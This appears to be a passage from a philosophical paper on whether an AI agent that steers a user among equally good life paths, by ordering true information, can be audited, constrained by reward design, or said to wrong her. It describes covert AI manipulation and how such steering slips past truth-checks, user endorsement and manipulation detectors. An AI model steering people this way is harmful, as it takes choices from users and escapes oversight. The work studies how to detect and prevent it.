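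Suppose that 60 per cent of those who started with research chose it, compared with 40 per cent of the others. Then the order must have decided the outcome for at least 20 per cent of people. It could have decided it for many more, because some might react against whatever they saw first and cancel out those who were drawn to it. Even if both groups split evenly, the order might have mattered to everybody. To narrow this down, the experimenters would try to predict each person's final choice from what she said at the start, without knowing which order she had been in. If they could do this almost perfectly, the order could have changed very few people's choices.

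They could also give some participants an agent that tries to steer each of them toward a target picked by coin toss. The agent could present only true material and choose only its order and emphasis. If the agent had no influence, half of these participants would reach their target by chance, whatever their inclinations, so a share much above half would show how far the agent could move them. Afterwards the experimenters would ask each participant which way the agent had been leaning, and if only half the guesses were right, that would mean participants hadn't noticed.

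A difference between the groups would not prove indeterminacy, since six months would leave people well short of full information and the gap might have closed with more time. The experimenters could check for this by having everyone go through the material again in the other order. If the groups then converged, Railton's hope that small steps lead to one informed self would be more plausible.

The version with targets would be hard to justify for a decision this important. Participants would have to agree beforehand that an agent might try to steer them, and that warning would probably make them more guarded than Maya is. Researchers might have to begin with smaller, reversible decisions, such as which evening course to take, but successful steering matters least in those decisions.

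## Whether such steering can be detected or limited

Steering that Maya would never notice might be obvious to the company that makes the agent, or to a regulator. Maya sees only her own life, while the company sees thousands of clients and can store every appointment the agent books. A regulator could ask the company for this information.

### Checks that a steered life passes

Checking whether the agent's forecast came true may not reveal steering, since a forecast can come true because someone acted on it, even when acting on it did harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer cancer patients. The centre uses a model to predict from each tumour's growth rate who will survive six months, and treats only patients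 with a good outlook. Fast-growing tumours shorten life but respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds the treatment from the patients it would help. They die sooner, as predicted, and the model separates survivors from the rest better than before.

In that example, the centre could discover the harm by comparing death rates before and after the change. Maya's case has no such measure, because by the theory's standards none of her three lives is the bad outcome.

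Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model's probabilities are accurate both before and after doctors start using it, then using it has not changed the outcomes it predicts. This suggests a better check. An auditor could apply the agent's forecasts to similar people it never helped. If the agent predicts that 90 per cent of people like Maya will choose research, but only 40 per cent of those it never helped do, the forecast depends on the agent's help.

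Another check is to ask Maya whether she endorses the result. This catches steering that people regret. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave below-average ratings to conversations with signs that the AI had led them to act against their values. But asking Maya can't distinguish between her three lives, because she would endorse whichever one she ended up living. An automated judge may be no better. When the researchers tested a model trained to score answers higher for being helpful, honest and harmless, it sometimes gave the higher score to the answer with more potential to disempower the user.

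Looking for falsehoods doesn't help either, because the agent can steer Maya by choosing whether she hears first about the laboratory or the retired scientist, while telling her the truth about both. Tools that look for manipulative language would miss this choice too. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from an AI with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that pointed out tactics such as flattery and false urgency, and the incentives behind them. Their beliefs shifted 78 per cent less towards the AI's objective than those of people without the interface.

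This large effect suggests that people can resist a push once they can see it. But the interface labels tactics in individual messages, so it would have nothing to label in an invitation to visit a laboratory in May. Both groups were also talking to an AI with a harmful aim, so the comparison doesn't show how often such warnings would make people distrust an honest one.

### Counting outcomes

Suppose an agent raises the chance that a client like Maya will choose to live near her family from 35 to 40 per cent. Her choice alone is almost no evidence of this steering. Someone who was 50 per cent confident that the agent was steering her this way, rather than leaving her alone, should move to 53 per cent if she chooses to live near her family and 48 per cent if she doesn't.

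Among 1,000 similar clients, we would expect 350 to choose their families if the AI did not steer them and 400 if it did. The standard deviation of the unsteered count is √(1,000 × 0.35 × 0.65), or about 15, so a count of 400 is 3.3 standard deviations above the baseline. Without steering, a count at least that high would occur in about one of every 2,000 groups of this size.

That calculation assumes that the auditor already knows the 35 per cent figure. If she has to estimate it from another 1,000 people, their choices also vary by chance. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is √(0.35 × 0.65/1,000 + 0.40 × 0.60/1,000), or about 2.2 percentage points, so the same 5-point shift is now only 2.3 standard errors. At the conventional 5 per cent significance level, she would miss a real shift of this size more than a third of the time. If she audited 100 agents that had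 no effect, she should expect about two of them to show a difference this large in either direction. Getting back to 3.3 standard errors would take a little over 2,000 people in each group.

Steering can also leave the totals unchanged, as when an agent leads some family-minded clients into research and as many scientifically minded clients back to their families. An auditor could detect this by recording people's inclinations at the start and comparing clients with unhelped people who had the same inclinations. Suppose that 70 per cent of unhelped people who lean towards research end up in it, but only 45 per cent of the agent's clients with that leaning do. The agent has changed where people end up, even if the totals match. Each subgroup is smaller than the full sample, so this audit needs more people.

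Following one client closely over time is a poor substitute. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers what an AI should do when people's moral preferences shift. A gradual change might be a considered view taking shape, which designers should respect, or instability, which they should ignore. To tell which it is, they need to know what caused the change. A chart of Maya's growing interest in research would look the same whether the cause was her own thinking or the order of her appointments.

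### When everyone has the same agent

These comparisons need people whom no agent has steered. If every agent shares a bias, perhaps because their makers all started from the same model, there may be no such people. Clients of different agents would then make similar choices, and an auditor could mistake the shared bias for what people want. People who refuse to use agents are likely to differ from Maya in other ways, and agents may still influence them through friends and employers who use them.

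Records from before agents existed avoid this problem, but they go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), which studies changing values in whole populations, notes that values also shift through cultural drift, generational change and sudden changes in environment. If the share of people choosing to live near their families rose from 35 to 40 per cent over a decade, agents might have caused the rise, but so might housing prices.

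A company could still randomize the order of its own clients' visits, as in the six-month experiment described earlier. This would reveal an effect of order even if every agent had the same bias, but the company would not learn which order was neutral.

### Asking other advisers

Maya could also consult several agents from different makers, without letting any of them see the others' advice. If one predicts that she would want research, another her family and another the community, she has a reason to ask why they disagree, even though any one of them alone might have sounded certain.

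Agreement among advisers is harder to interpret. If three advisers each picked one of Maya's three possible lives at random, they would all agree one time in nine. If each had an 80 per cent chance of picking research and a 10 per cent chance of picking each alternative, they would all agree about half the time. Unanimous advice is therefore evidence that something makes the advisers favour the same choice, but that could be a fact about Maya or a tendency the models share.

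Extra advisers would also influence Maya. She has to hear them in some order, and each will choose which true stories to tell her. Consulting them probably protects her better from one agent's particular bias than from the general effect of having others manage her reflection.

### A record of what she saw

A record of the agent's choices can provide evidence that a single outcome can't. Suppose the agent arranges 100 pairs of activities for Maya over several years, and an auditor can tell which order of each pair favours research. If the agent had chosen each order by tossing a coin, the chance of it favouring research 65 or more times would be less than 1 in 500. An auditor who saw this pattern would have good reason to ask for an explanation, even with records from only one client.

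The explanation might be innocent. The agent may have been responding to Maya's repeated questions about science, or the laboratory may have been easier to book. The record therefore needs to include the options the agent rejected, its reasons, and its forecast of what she would choose under each order. An auditor with only a list of appointments could not tell what else Maya might have seen.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026), which reports on a meeting of thirty experts in Valencia in March 2026, argues that accountability requires enough information to reconstruct how an agent came to act, including the data, the model version and any approvals. But collecting that information is a form of surveillance. Maya's record would include her doubts about God and what she said about her sister. The paper recommends research on giving different people access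 to different layers of a record, and on ways to verify that nobody has altered it.

They also warn that records and explanations are not enough unless someone has the knowledge and authority to intervene. Maya may not want that job. Smith and colleagues tested an early version of their interface, which included a panel listing every tactic found so far, with 12 volunteers. The volunteers rarely used the panel and described the amount of information as overwhelming. A ten-year record would be far longer, so a paid auditor or another AI would probably have to read it.

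### Would it have worked for anything?

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith considers another way to separate insight from brainwashing. If a method of persuasion would have worked whatever it was used to argue for, that counts against it. An orator who can convince people of anything is a dubious guide to what they should value, even when what he says is sensible.

An auditor could apply this test to Maya's agent by using the randomly chosen targets from the six-month experiment. If the agent can lead 90 per cent of similar clients to whichever of the three lives it targets, its success in leading Maya to research would be very little evidence that research suited her. The auditor would not need an unsteered group, because she would be comparing results for clients steered toward different targets.

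Carlsmith sees two problems with the test. People become attached to whichever town and family they grow up with, so Maya's love for her parents might fail it. Some suspicious influences would also pass, because they work only through their particular content. His example of a novel that turns altruists into egoists may be one, since a different book wouldn't have the same effect. He also notes that we usually distrust a method that can persuade people of anything because it doesn't track the truth, but this reason doesn't apply if there is no independent truth about what to value.

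The test is more useful for measuring how much power an agent has over its clients. If a company finds that its agent can reliably lead similar people to opposite lives, the agent's forecasts shouldn't reassure anyone. The test can't show whether Maya's own change of mind was sound.

### Eight objectives for an agent that changes people

Designers could try to prevent steering by giving the agent an objective that doesn't reward it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examined this approach in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They adapted the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent takes actions that change the state of the world and earn rewards. In their version, the actions can also change the person, and therefore the reward function used to evaluate the results. They say that an agent influences someone if it makes her reward functions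 more or less likely to develop in some way than if it did nothing.

They compared eight objectives:

| Objective | Preferences that score the result | Main problem | Needs a no-agent baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The ones she has at each moment | Rewards making her easier to satisfy | No |
| Final | The ones she ends up with | Permits any influence she later approves of | No |
| Initial | The ones she starts with | Can lock her in, or pursue an old goal that now makes her unhappy | No |
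| Natural shifts | The ones she would have had at each moment without the agent | Gives up on improving her preferences beyond that course, and can still push her away from it | Yes |
| Constrained real-time | The ones she has at each moment, if they develop as they would have without the agent | Often permits only inaction | Yes |
| Myopic | The ones she has now, looking one step ahead | Some influence pays off at once, and the agent plans badly | No |
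| Privileged | A single set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it | No |
| ParetoUD | All the ones she could come to have, with none scoring the result below inaction | Often permits only inaction | Yes |

Their example of the real-time objective is Bob, who doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his present preferences but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores +100 by his new preferences. The total over three steps is +100, so the AI scores higher by converting him. The final objective is worse because it ignores his original preferences.

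Serving Bob's initial preferences would protect him, but this approach fails in an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An agent that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there while he is miserable. The natural-shifts objective also fails, because without the agent he would have gone on wanting to be a poet.

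A shorter planning horizon removes some incentives to influence people, because the influence has less time to increase the agent's reward. It can also make the agent ignore delayed harms. For example, clickbait gets an immediate click but makes users trust the recommendations less later, so an agent that plans only one step ahead will choose it.

Carroll and colleagues proposed the last objective, ParetoUD (UD for "unambiguous desirability"), themselves. It allows influence as long as the result is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that can't be made better according to one set without becoming worse according to another. This resembles acting only where all of Maya's idealizations agree, but it counts every reachable set of preferences, so even a foolish set, such as Bob's as a conspiracy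 theorist, can rule out a policy.

Suppose the only preferences Maya could come to have are those of her three informed selves, and each self gives her favourite life 1 point and the others 0. Without the agent, the selves expect 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 points, the same as Maya's chances of each life. Raising the chance of one life must lower the chance of another, so the rule forbids any change in the odds.

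Another option is a part-time job at a laboratory near Maya's parents' home, which the scientific and family-minded selves score at 0.7 and the religious self at 0.3. All three do better than they would expect to without the agent, so the rule lets the agent steer her towards the job. But if her chance of joining the community without the agent had been 35 per cent, the religious self would have vetoed the job. The rule protects every self, but how much it protects each one depends on what would have happened without the agent.

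Kanwal and Tran object that since inaction always passes, ParetoUD would probably recommend it in many real situations. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that if no action passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. That suggestion seems too strong in Maya's case, since she has three good options and wants help choosing.

### Removing the reason to steer

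A more targeted approach leaves the agent free to act but doesn't reward it for changing what a person wants. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use the term "delicate" for parts of the world that are easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. Their main example is a person's preferences. They train the agent to maximize only the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part.

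In the simplest case that Farquhar and colleagues describe, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path would earn 10, but a man is standing on it, and the agent could push him into a river. Farquhar and colleagues calculate the reward as though he were still on the path, whatever the agent does to him. The agent therefore gains nothing by pushing him and takes the long path. If he falls in by accident, the agent will take the short path.

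In the earlier scoring example, steering Maya towards research raised the agent's expected score from 7.1 to 9.5 points. With a path-specific objective, the designer would calculate the score as though her odds had stayed at 40, 35 and 25 per cent. The agent's expected score would be 7.1 whichever visit it booked first, so it would have no reason to prefer the order that favours research.

The idea builds on *Agent Incentives* (2021), which shows how to read an agent's incentives from a causal diagram. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of causes runs from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. Cutting the chain removes the incentive. But the diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and someone must know the causes to draw it.

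An AI system can still change people's preferences after its incentive to do so is removed. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. The path-specific versions changed users' preferences less than the ordinary one, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Maya's agent could likewise change what she wants just by booking one visit first.

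Farquhar and colleagues say that their method makes an agent safe only if unmotivated side effects are unlikely to be bad, which is hard to prove. Indeterminacy may help, because if Maya's three lives are all admissible, the theory gives no reason to call an accidental drift into one of them bad. A path-specific objective wouldn't keep her from drifting, but the life she ended up in would no longer be the one that best suited the agent's score.

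The method requires the designer to specify a baseline for how Maya's preferences would have developed by default. The designer could simulate their development under some trusted policy, assume a simple rule for how preferences change, or freeze them as they are now. Freezing is the easiest to define, but it means judging ten years of help by what Maya wants today. The simulation has to describe someone who has had the agent's appointments but whose preferences developed as if she hadn't. No such person exists, so experiments can't check the answer without further assumptions, except for effects over a single step.

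### Limits on how she changes

Kanwal and Tran turn their standards for acceptable changes in preferences into five constraints, which they call "meta-preferences". Three concern whether a person's wants, goals, identity and values are coherent, whether she endorses the result, and whether her factual beliefs are accurate. The other two require the agent to leave her more options when it is less sure what she wants, and to keep its influence on her preferences within a fixed limit.

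Requiring endorsement and accurate beliefs does little to protect Maya, since all three of her lives can satisfy both requirements. The coherence requirement might even encourage steering, because it caps the total conflict among her preferences over time and she is torn from the start. The agent could stay under the cap by weakening her interest in science or her attachment to her family, and the sooner it did so, the less conflict would accumulate.

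Requiring the agent to keep a person's options open is more helpful, since this applies when her preferences conflict as well as when the agent is uncertain. But the requirement weakens as she becomes more decided, whether or not the agent influenced her decision.

The limit on influence addresses steering most directly. At each moment, Kanwal and Tran compare a person's average preferences under the agent with her average preferences under a baseline policy. They cap both the gap at any moment and the sum of the gaps over time. A shift of 5 points that lasts ten years therefore counts ten times as much toward the second cap as one that lasts a year, which seems right because it affects ten times as much of her life.

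Comparing averages can miss a large effect. Suppose Maya's interest in research would stay near 6 out of 10 without the agent, but with the agent it has an equal chance of rising to 10 or falling to 2. The average is 6 in both cases, so the measured influence is zero. The definition Carroll and colleagues use would count this as influence because it compares all the courses her interest could take and their probabilities. Designers could adopt that stricter comparison, but they would need much more data to estimate it.

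### Neutral compared with what?

If Maya's idealized preferences are indeterminate, designers have no correct set of preferences to compare hers with. They can still compare hers with a default, such as what she would have come to want without the agent, because that depends on what would have happened, not on what is best for her.

The difficulty is choosing the default. Suppose people like Maya have a 40 per cent chance of ending up in research if they use no agent, 46 per cent if they use an agent that always books the first available visit, and 38 per cent if they see a human careers adviser. An agent that makes the chance 43 per cent steers her towards research compared with no agent or the human adviser, but away from it compared with the agent that books the first visit. More data would make the percentages more precise but would not show which default to use.

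Kanwal and Tran say that the choice of baseline should depend on the setting. A designer of teaching software, for example, might compare the software with a human tutor. They also point out that no intervention is a bad baseline when addiction or discrimination is already shaping someone's preferences. Carroll and colleagues show that the mathematics can't settle the matter, because changing the story behind an example, while keeping all its numbers the same, can make influence that seemed objectionable seem desirable.

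Maya could choose the default herself before the agent starts work. She might ask for equal time at the laboratory, with her family and in the religious community, in an order decided by coin toss where deadlines allow. Her rule wouldn't be neutral in any deep sense, because other rules would give her different odds, and a random order will sometimes be inconvenient. But neither the agent nor its maker could arrange the order to favour the life it preferred, and an auditor could check the record against the rule without knowing what Maya ought to want.

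## Whether steering among equally defensible outcomes wrongs the person

Suppose that Maya's agent steered her into research, that no audit caught it, and that she is happy there. Many people would feel that the agent has wronged her, but it is surprisingly hard to say how. A defender of the agent could argue like this:

1. Each of the three lives would have been as good for Maya as the others.
2. She will endorse whichever life she reaches.
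3. Some influence or other was bound to decide which one she reached.
4. So she has lost nothing through the agent's influence.
5. An influence that costs a person nothing does not wrong her.
6. So the agent has not wronged Maya.

### Violin lessons and health plans

Parents steer their children all the time. Rosati begins *Preference-Formation and Personal Good* (2006) with the problem that we have more desires than we can satisfy in one life, and some pursuits become impossible as we age. Parents face this problem on their child's behalf. If a couple start their daughter on the violin at five, they use up afternoons she could have spent becoming a gymnast. At twenty she may love the violin, though she would have loved gymnastics just as much had they chosen it. Hardly anyone would say her parents wronged her.

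*Freedom and Influence in Formative Education* argues that nobody can appeal to innate tendencies to show that the violin was her parents' wish and some other inclination was really hers. On its account, a desire is a person's own if she can exercise first-person authority over it, roughly by standing behind it as hers, and she can do this with desires she acquired through her education. Maya can stand behind her love of research in the same way.

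Adults can't escape influence either. Open for Debate's *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2021) reports that people tend to buy from the first salesperson who greets them in a car showroom. It also reports that voters without a strong preference tend to pick the candidate at the top of the ballot, and every ballot has to put some name there.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has written about nudges, which are ways of presenting options that make one choice more likely without forbidding the others. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) imagines Mary, whose health insurer automatically enrols her in a cheap plan with limited coverage, which she prefers to the alternatives. In a parallel world, the insurer enrols her in an expensive plan with generous coverage, and she prefers that one. Any default has to be one plan or another, and Mary will be content with either.

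Maya's agent also had to book something first. If it had gone through her options alphabetically and she had ended up in the religious community as a result, nobody would say the agent had wronged her. The defender asks why it would be worse for the agent to bring about the same result on purpose.

### "Equally defensible" and "equally good"

Maya would endorse any of the three lives, but it does not follow that they are equally good. In Bykvist's example, a woman would regret either marrying or staying single. Bykvist gives numbers for a case of this kind, with positive numbers for a life she favours and negative numbers for one she dislikes. If she marries, she will rate married life at −2 and single life at 0. If she stays single, she will rate single life at 6 and married life at 8.

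Regret can't guide her, but Bykvist thinks single life is better for her, because she would favour it while living it and dislike married life while living that. In his view, how she would feel in one life about the other is irrelevant.

His other example is closer to Maya's case. A philosopher can teach at Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and will prefer whichever life he chooses. In Bykvist's numbers for such a case, one self is neutral about the life he leads and another rates his at 8. Each prefers his own life, but one life is clearly better. So if the scientific Maya would rate her life at 8, the family-minded Maya hers at 6 and the religious Maya hers at 9, an agent that steered her towards her family would have left her worse off than either alternative would have, although she would endorse the result.

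This depends on comparing how strongly different possible selves feel, which raises the same problem of scale that made it hard to add up the views of a younger and an older Maya. Bykvist answers that we routinely make such comparisons, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He also suggests measuring each self's attitudes from something that self is indifferent to. That gives the selves a common zero, but it doesn't show that one point stands for the same strength of feeling in a scientist as in a nun.

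Even if the comparison fails, the defender hasn't shown that the lives are equally good. If Maya's idealized preferences are indeterminate, there is no fact about whether research was worse for her than life near her family. The defender can say that nobody can truthfully call her harmed, but not that she is definitely unharmed. Similarly, if it is indeterminate whether a man is bald, it would be a mistake to assure him that he isn't.

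The difference matters when the agent steers someone more than once. Suppose the agent could get Maya a research post at £60,000. Instead it steers her to part-time work near her family, and three years later to the same research post at £50,000. Each move is defensible, because at least one of her advisors approves of it. But every advisor would rather she had the post at £60,000 than at £50,000, so the two moves together have left her determinately worse off. This could not have happened if the lives had been exactly equal in value, because both versions of the research post would have been exactly as good as family life, and so as good as each other.

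The defender can repair the argument by adding that the agent must never leave Maya with an outcome that all her advisors rank below another she could have had. This rule is reasonable and lets the defender keep a weaker premise, that nothing available to Maya was determinately better for her than what she got.

### What her endorsement is worth

Richard Thaler and Sunstein proposed in *Nudge* (2008) that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein finds the test easy to apply to a man who wants to take his heart medicine but forgets and is glad of a reminder, and to a smoker who wants to quit and welcomes help. Mary is a harder case, as is Thomas, who is unsure whether to have an operation and will follow his doctor's advice for or against it, depending on which danger the doctor emphasizes.

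Sunstein accepts that Mary and Thomas will think themselves better off whichever way someone nudges them. He thinks the test is still useful because it rules out nudges that people would dislike. To choose among the rest, he would examine people's welfare directly, or look at what informed people typically select when making an active choice. He admits that it may not be entirely comforting when a nudge passes the test by altering people's preferences, and recalls the end of *1984*, where the hero loves Big Brother. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find that the test is also indeterminate for choices that transform a person's life, because people might be happy either way. They think considering people's welfare might settle some of these cases.

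These suggestions don't help Maya much. Inquiring into her welfare leads back to the three idealizations. And if 40 per cent of informed people like her choose research, the agent still can't work out from that what to do about her.

The economist Robert Sugden objects in *Better off, as judged by themselves* (2017) that approval is a weaker test than Sunstein allows. He points out that Thomas's judgement depends on the context in which he makes it, so it can't determine which context he should choose in. Thomas's approval may not last, either, since shortly before the operation he might look at a website that emphasizes the risks and wish he had refused. Sugden also thinks Sunstein's inquiry into welfare relies on latent preferences, meaning those that fully informed people would reveal if they made no errors. He sees no good psychological reason to believe that people have such preferences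 independent of context. If he is right, many ordinary choices involve something like Maya's predicament.

Maya might endorse research on a good day at the laboratory and doubt it after Sunday lunch with her sister. The defender can reply that ten years of work give her skills, friends and habits that a leaflet in a doctor's surgery wouldn't, so her endorsement should be more robust than Thomas's. This is plausible, but the argument then needs endorsement that holds up in many contexts, and a satisfied remark to the agent doesn't establish that. *Agentic preferences* (Fabian and Dold, 2023) offers a conditional defence of nudging people whose preferences depend on the nudge, drawing on an account of how they learn.

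Another reason to distrust endorsement comes from Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983). *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn 2011) explains that Elster was interested in people who unconsciously change their preferences to fit the options they have. Elster illustrates this with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. After four years in the city, Maya may say that living near her parents would have been stifling. If she thinks so only because it has become hard to move back, her opinion is poor evidence that research suits her. One could test this by offering her a good job near home and seeing whether her wish to live near her parents returns.

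Asking whether she also approves of her own desires doesn't help. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman who was brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she could get rid of that reluctance. Her upbringing may explain the wish, so the wish can't show that becoming obedient would make her more autonomous.

Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) gives defenders a good reply. Khader argues that adaptive preferences call for intervention when they conflict with a person's basic flourishing and formed in conditions that were bad for it. She is thinking of people who have come to accept deprivation. Maya is comfortably off in all three lives and has good work or good company in each, so her preferences don't fit this description.

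But Khader asks whether a preference is bad for the person, whereas Elster, at least as Colburn develops his view, asks whether it is really hers. Steering could therefore leave Maya with a preference that isn't bad for her but isn't really hers either.

### An influence that somebody aims

Something was bound to influence Maya, but that doesn't mean somebody had to aim the influence at a particular result. Suppose she decides to choose between two holidays by tossing a coin, and her sister secretly swaps in a coin with two heads. Maya could reasonably be annoyed, even though a coin was going to decide anyway and she will enjoy either holiday.

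The comparison with upbringing is also weaker than it looks. Parents can't ask an infant which language she would like to speak, and she can't learn to choose until someone has taught her a good deal. Maya is an adult who can already weigh research against her family. An insurer likewise doesn't have to give Mary a default, since it could ask her to pick a plan before her cover starts. She would then make the choice herself, though the order of the plans on the form might still affect her.

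The defender can answer that this shows only that the agent had an alternative, and that Maya would have been no better off with it. That answer is correct if a complaint has to rest on a loss. In an example of Arthur Ripstein's, a man lets himself into a stranger's empty house, takes a nap, and leaves everything as he found it. The owner has lost nothing and may never find out, but most people think the man wronged him. If they are right, an influence that leaves a person no worse off can wrong her too, and step 5 is false.

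### Complaints that need no loss

Maya could say that the choice was hers to make. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, observes that philosophers have written at length about what changing preferences mean for rational choice but very little about what they mean for autonomy. A useful starting point is Colburn's definition of autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. Maya asked her agent only to find out what she would want on reflection, so when it found three answers, it should have come back to her.

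Defenders can reply that she delegated the whole matter, and that people who delegate accept that others will fill in the details. This works for details such as which flat to rent, but it is hard to call a religious vocation a detail. Defenders can also reply that she agreed to every appointment, so in a sense she made the choice herself, one step at a time. That would work if she had known that the order of the appointments would probably decide the outcome.

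She could also complain that the agent manipulated her by hiding what it was doing. In Colburn's account, influence is covert when the true explanation of someone's commitment is necessarily hidden from her, meaning that it would no longer be the explanation if she knew it. He borrows Roger Crisp's example of a cinema that flashes ice cream advertisements too briefly for the audience to notice. They come out wanting ice cream and think they want it for its merits. Colburn thinks covert influence undermines autonomy because the person isn't deciding for herself. The fox is also covertly influenced, since he couldn't go on believing that the grapes were sour if he knew why he believed it. Someone who knows that an option is closed and deliberately sets out to value what she has left isn't covertly influenced.

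Maya's case falls somewhere between these. She is telling the truth when she says she chose research because the problems fascinate her, whereas the cinema audience is mistaken about why they want ice cream. But she can't explain why her fascination outweighed missing her parents, and the agent can. If she could learn about the order of her visits and remain just as keen, the influence wasn't covert in Colburn's sense, even though the agent never told her about it. That result helps a defender of the steering, but it seems too lenient, because the agent's silence still deprived her of the chance to ask for a different order. Colburn presents the absence of covert influence as necessary for independence and leaves open whether it is sufficient, so a critic can accept his account and require more than that.

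Her remaining complaint is about power. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her choices at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a kind master may live as he likes, but only because the master allows it. Pettit calls this domination, and thinks it ends only when something forces the powerful party to respect the interests and opinions of the people under him. If the agent, or the company that controls it, could have led Maya into any of the three lives with nothing to stop it, she has this complaint even if it never used that power.

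One defence is that Maya can dismiss her agent, whereas a slave can't dismiss a master. This gives her some control if she can find a substantially different agent and she hasn't come to depend on this one for her job and friends. Defenders add that doctors, teachers and spouses also have great influence over people, and that it would be absurd to call them all dominators. Pettit can agree, because professional rules, the law and the option of leaving all limit that influence. Whether Maya's agent dominates her therefore depends on whether anything comparable limits its influence.

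### An open, disinterested or random agent

The complaints respond differently to changes in how the agent behaves:

| Complaint | Agent tells her what it is doing | Agent has no interest in the result | Agent picks her life at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choice was hers | Survives unless she can refuse | Survives | Survives unless she agreed to it |
| Hidden influence | Mostly disappears | Survives | Survives if the agent then steers her secretly |
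| Unchecked power | Survives unless she can stop it | Survives | Survives unless something binds the agent to the draw |

Telling the person about the steering helps most with the objection that it manipulates her. But an agent that announces, "I am going to make research more likely for you," and continues whatever she says still dominates her, though openly. If she can refuse, openness also answers her complaint that the choice was hers, because she makes the choice by going ahead. It then gives her some protection against unchecked power too, but only while she can refuse without losing too much.

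Removing the agent's interest in the result does little to lessen the wrong to the person. An interest makes steering more likely and adds the grievance that someone used her for profit, but a disinterested stranger who secretly arranged her career would still have taken the decision from her. An agent with no purpose at all, whom some people would be reluctant to accuse of manipulation, is better described as booking visits carelessly than as steering towards a target.

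The agent might pick one of the three lives at random and then steer Maya toward it. This removes favouritism, but the agent still manages her as much as before. Randomizing only the order of her visits and letting her draw her own conclusions is much less objectionable, especially if Maya chose that rule herself.

### The same push for everyone

Another complaint arises only when one agent serves many people. Suppose a million people are in Maya's position and 400,000 of them would go into research without an agent. An agent that raises each person's chance of going into research by 5 percentage points adds 50,000 researchers. None of the million can show that she is one of the 50,000, and the defender will again tell each of them that she has lost nothing.

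Parents influence millions of people too, but not all in the same direction. If a million couples each tilted a child's chance by 5 points, half of them towards research and half away from it, the number who went into research would probably stay within a thousand or so of 400,000. A single agent that tilted every child's chance by 5 points in the same direction would shift that number by about 50,000.

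Some of the harm is ordinary. Fifty thousand extra scientists will compete for the same posts, which makes research a worse life than it was when the three idealizations were drawn up for one woman. If the extra scientists would all otherwise have joined religious communities, the communities' recruits fall from 250,000 to 200,000, and some communities may close. People who come later then have fewer good lives to choose from. They can also learn less from other people's choices, because thousands of contented scientists are weak evidence that research is a good life if the same agent recommended it to all of them.

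The rest of the complaint is about power. Ruan cites Maas (2023), which treats unaccountable machine-learning power as a form of domination. A company that can shift 50,000 careers without persuading anyone in public has a kind of power that people usually expect governments to justify having. A single client who dismisses her agent does almost nothing to limit that power.

Defenders can point out that churches, schools and television have also pushed millions of people in the same direction, and that the arithmetic overstates how independent parents are of one another. They can add that if the three lives really are equally good, moving people between them leaves total well-being unchanged. The historical comparison is fair, but people have objected to state churches and monopoly broadcasters for similar reasons, and those institutions at least operated openly. The claim about total well-being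 holds only while the shift is too small to affect how good each life is.

This complaint and Maya's own need different remedies. Openness doesn't remove this one, because a tilt that everyone knows about can still crowd the laboratories. The agent's having no interest in the result doesn't help either, since an accidental tilt would have the same effect. But if the agent made a separate random draw for each client, with the chances set to match what people would have done without the agent, the totals would hardly change, though each client would still have had her life picked for her.

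### Whether being steered is itself a loss

Some of these disputes are about well-being, such as whether the lives are equally good, whether Maya's later approval is reliable, and whether crowding makes research worse. Others are about autonomy, or in Pettit's case freedom, and concern whose choice it was, what the agent hid, and who could have stopped it. Someone could therefore accept everything the defender says about Maya's well-being and still think the agent wronged her.

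The division isn't complete, because people often care how they came to lead their lives. Suppose the agent asked each informed Maya whether she would prefer the actual Maya to reach that life by her own decision or through unnoticed steering. If all three preferred that she decide for herself, then research she chose would be determinately better for her than research the agent steered her into, by the same rule that ranked the dull job last. Steering would then make her worse off by the theory's own standards, and step 4 would fail even though no advisor had changed her mind about which life was best.

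A defender can doubt that all three would agree. The religious Maya may believe that God led her to the community through a hundred small accidents, and she may not mind that a computer program arranged some of them. The scientific Maya may care about her results and think it rather self-absorbed to ask how she got there. If even one of them is sincerely indifferent, the rule does not settle the case. Others may mind a great deal, and the agent can ask the actual Maya how much she would mind before it books the first visit.
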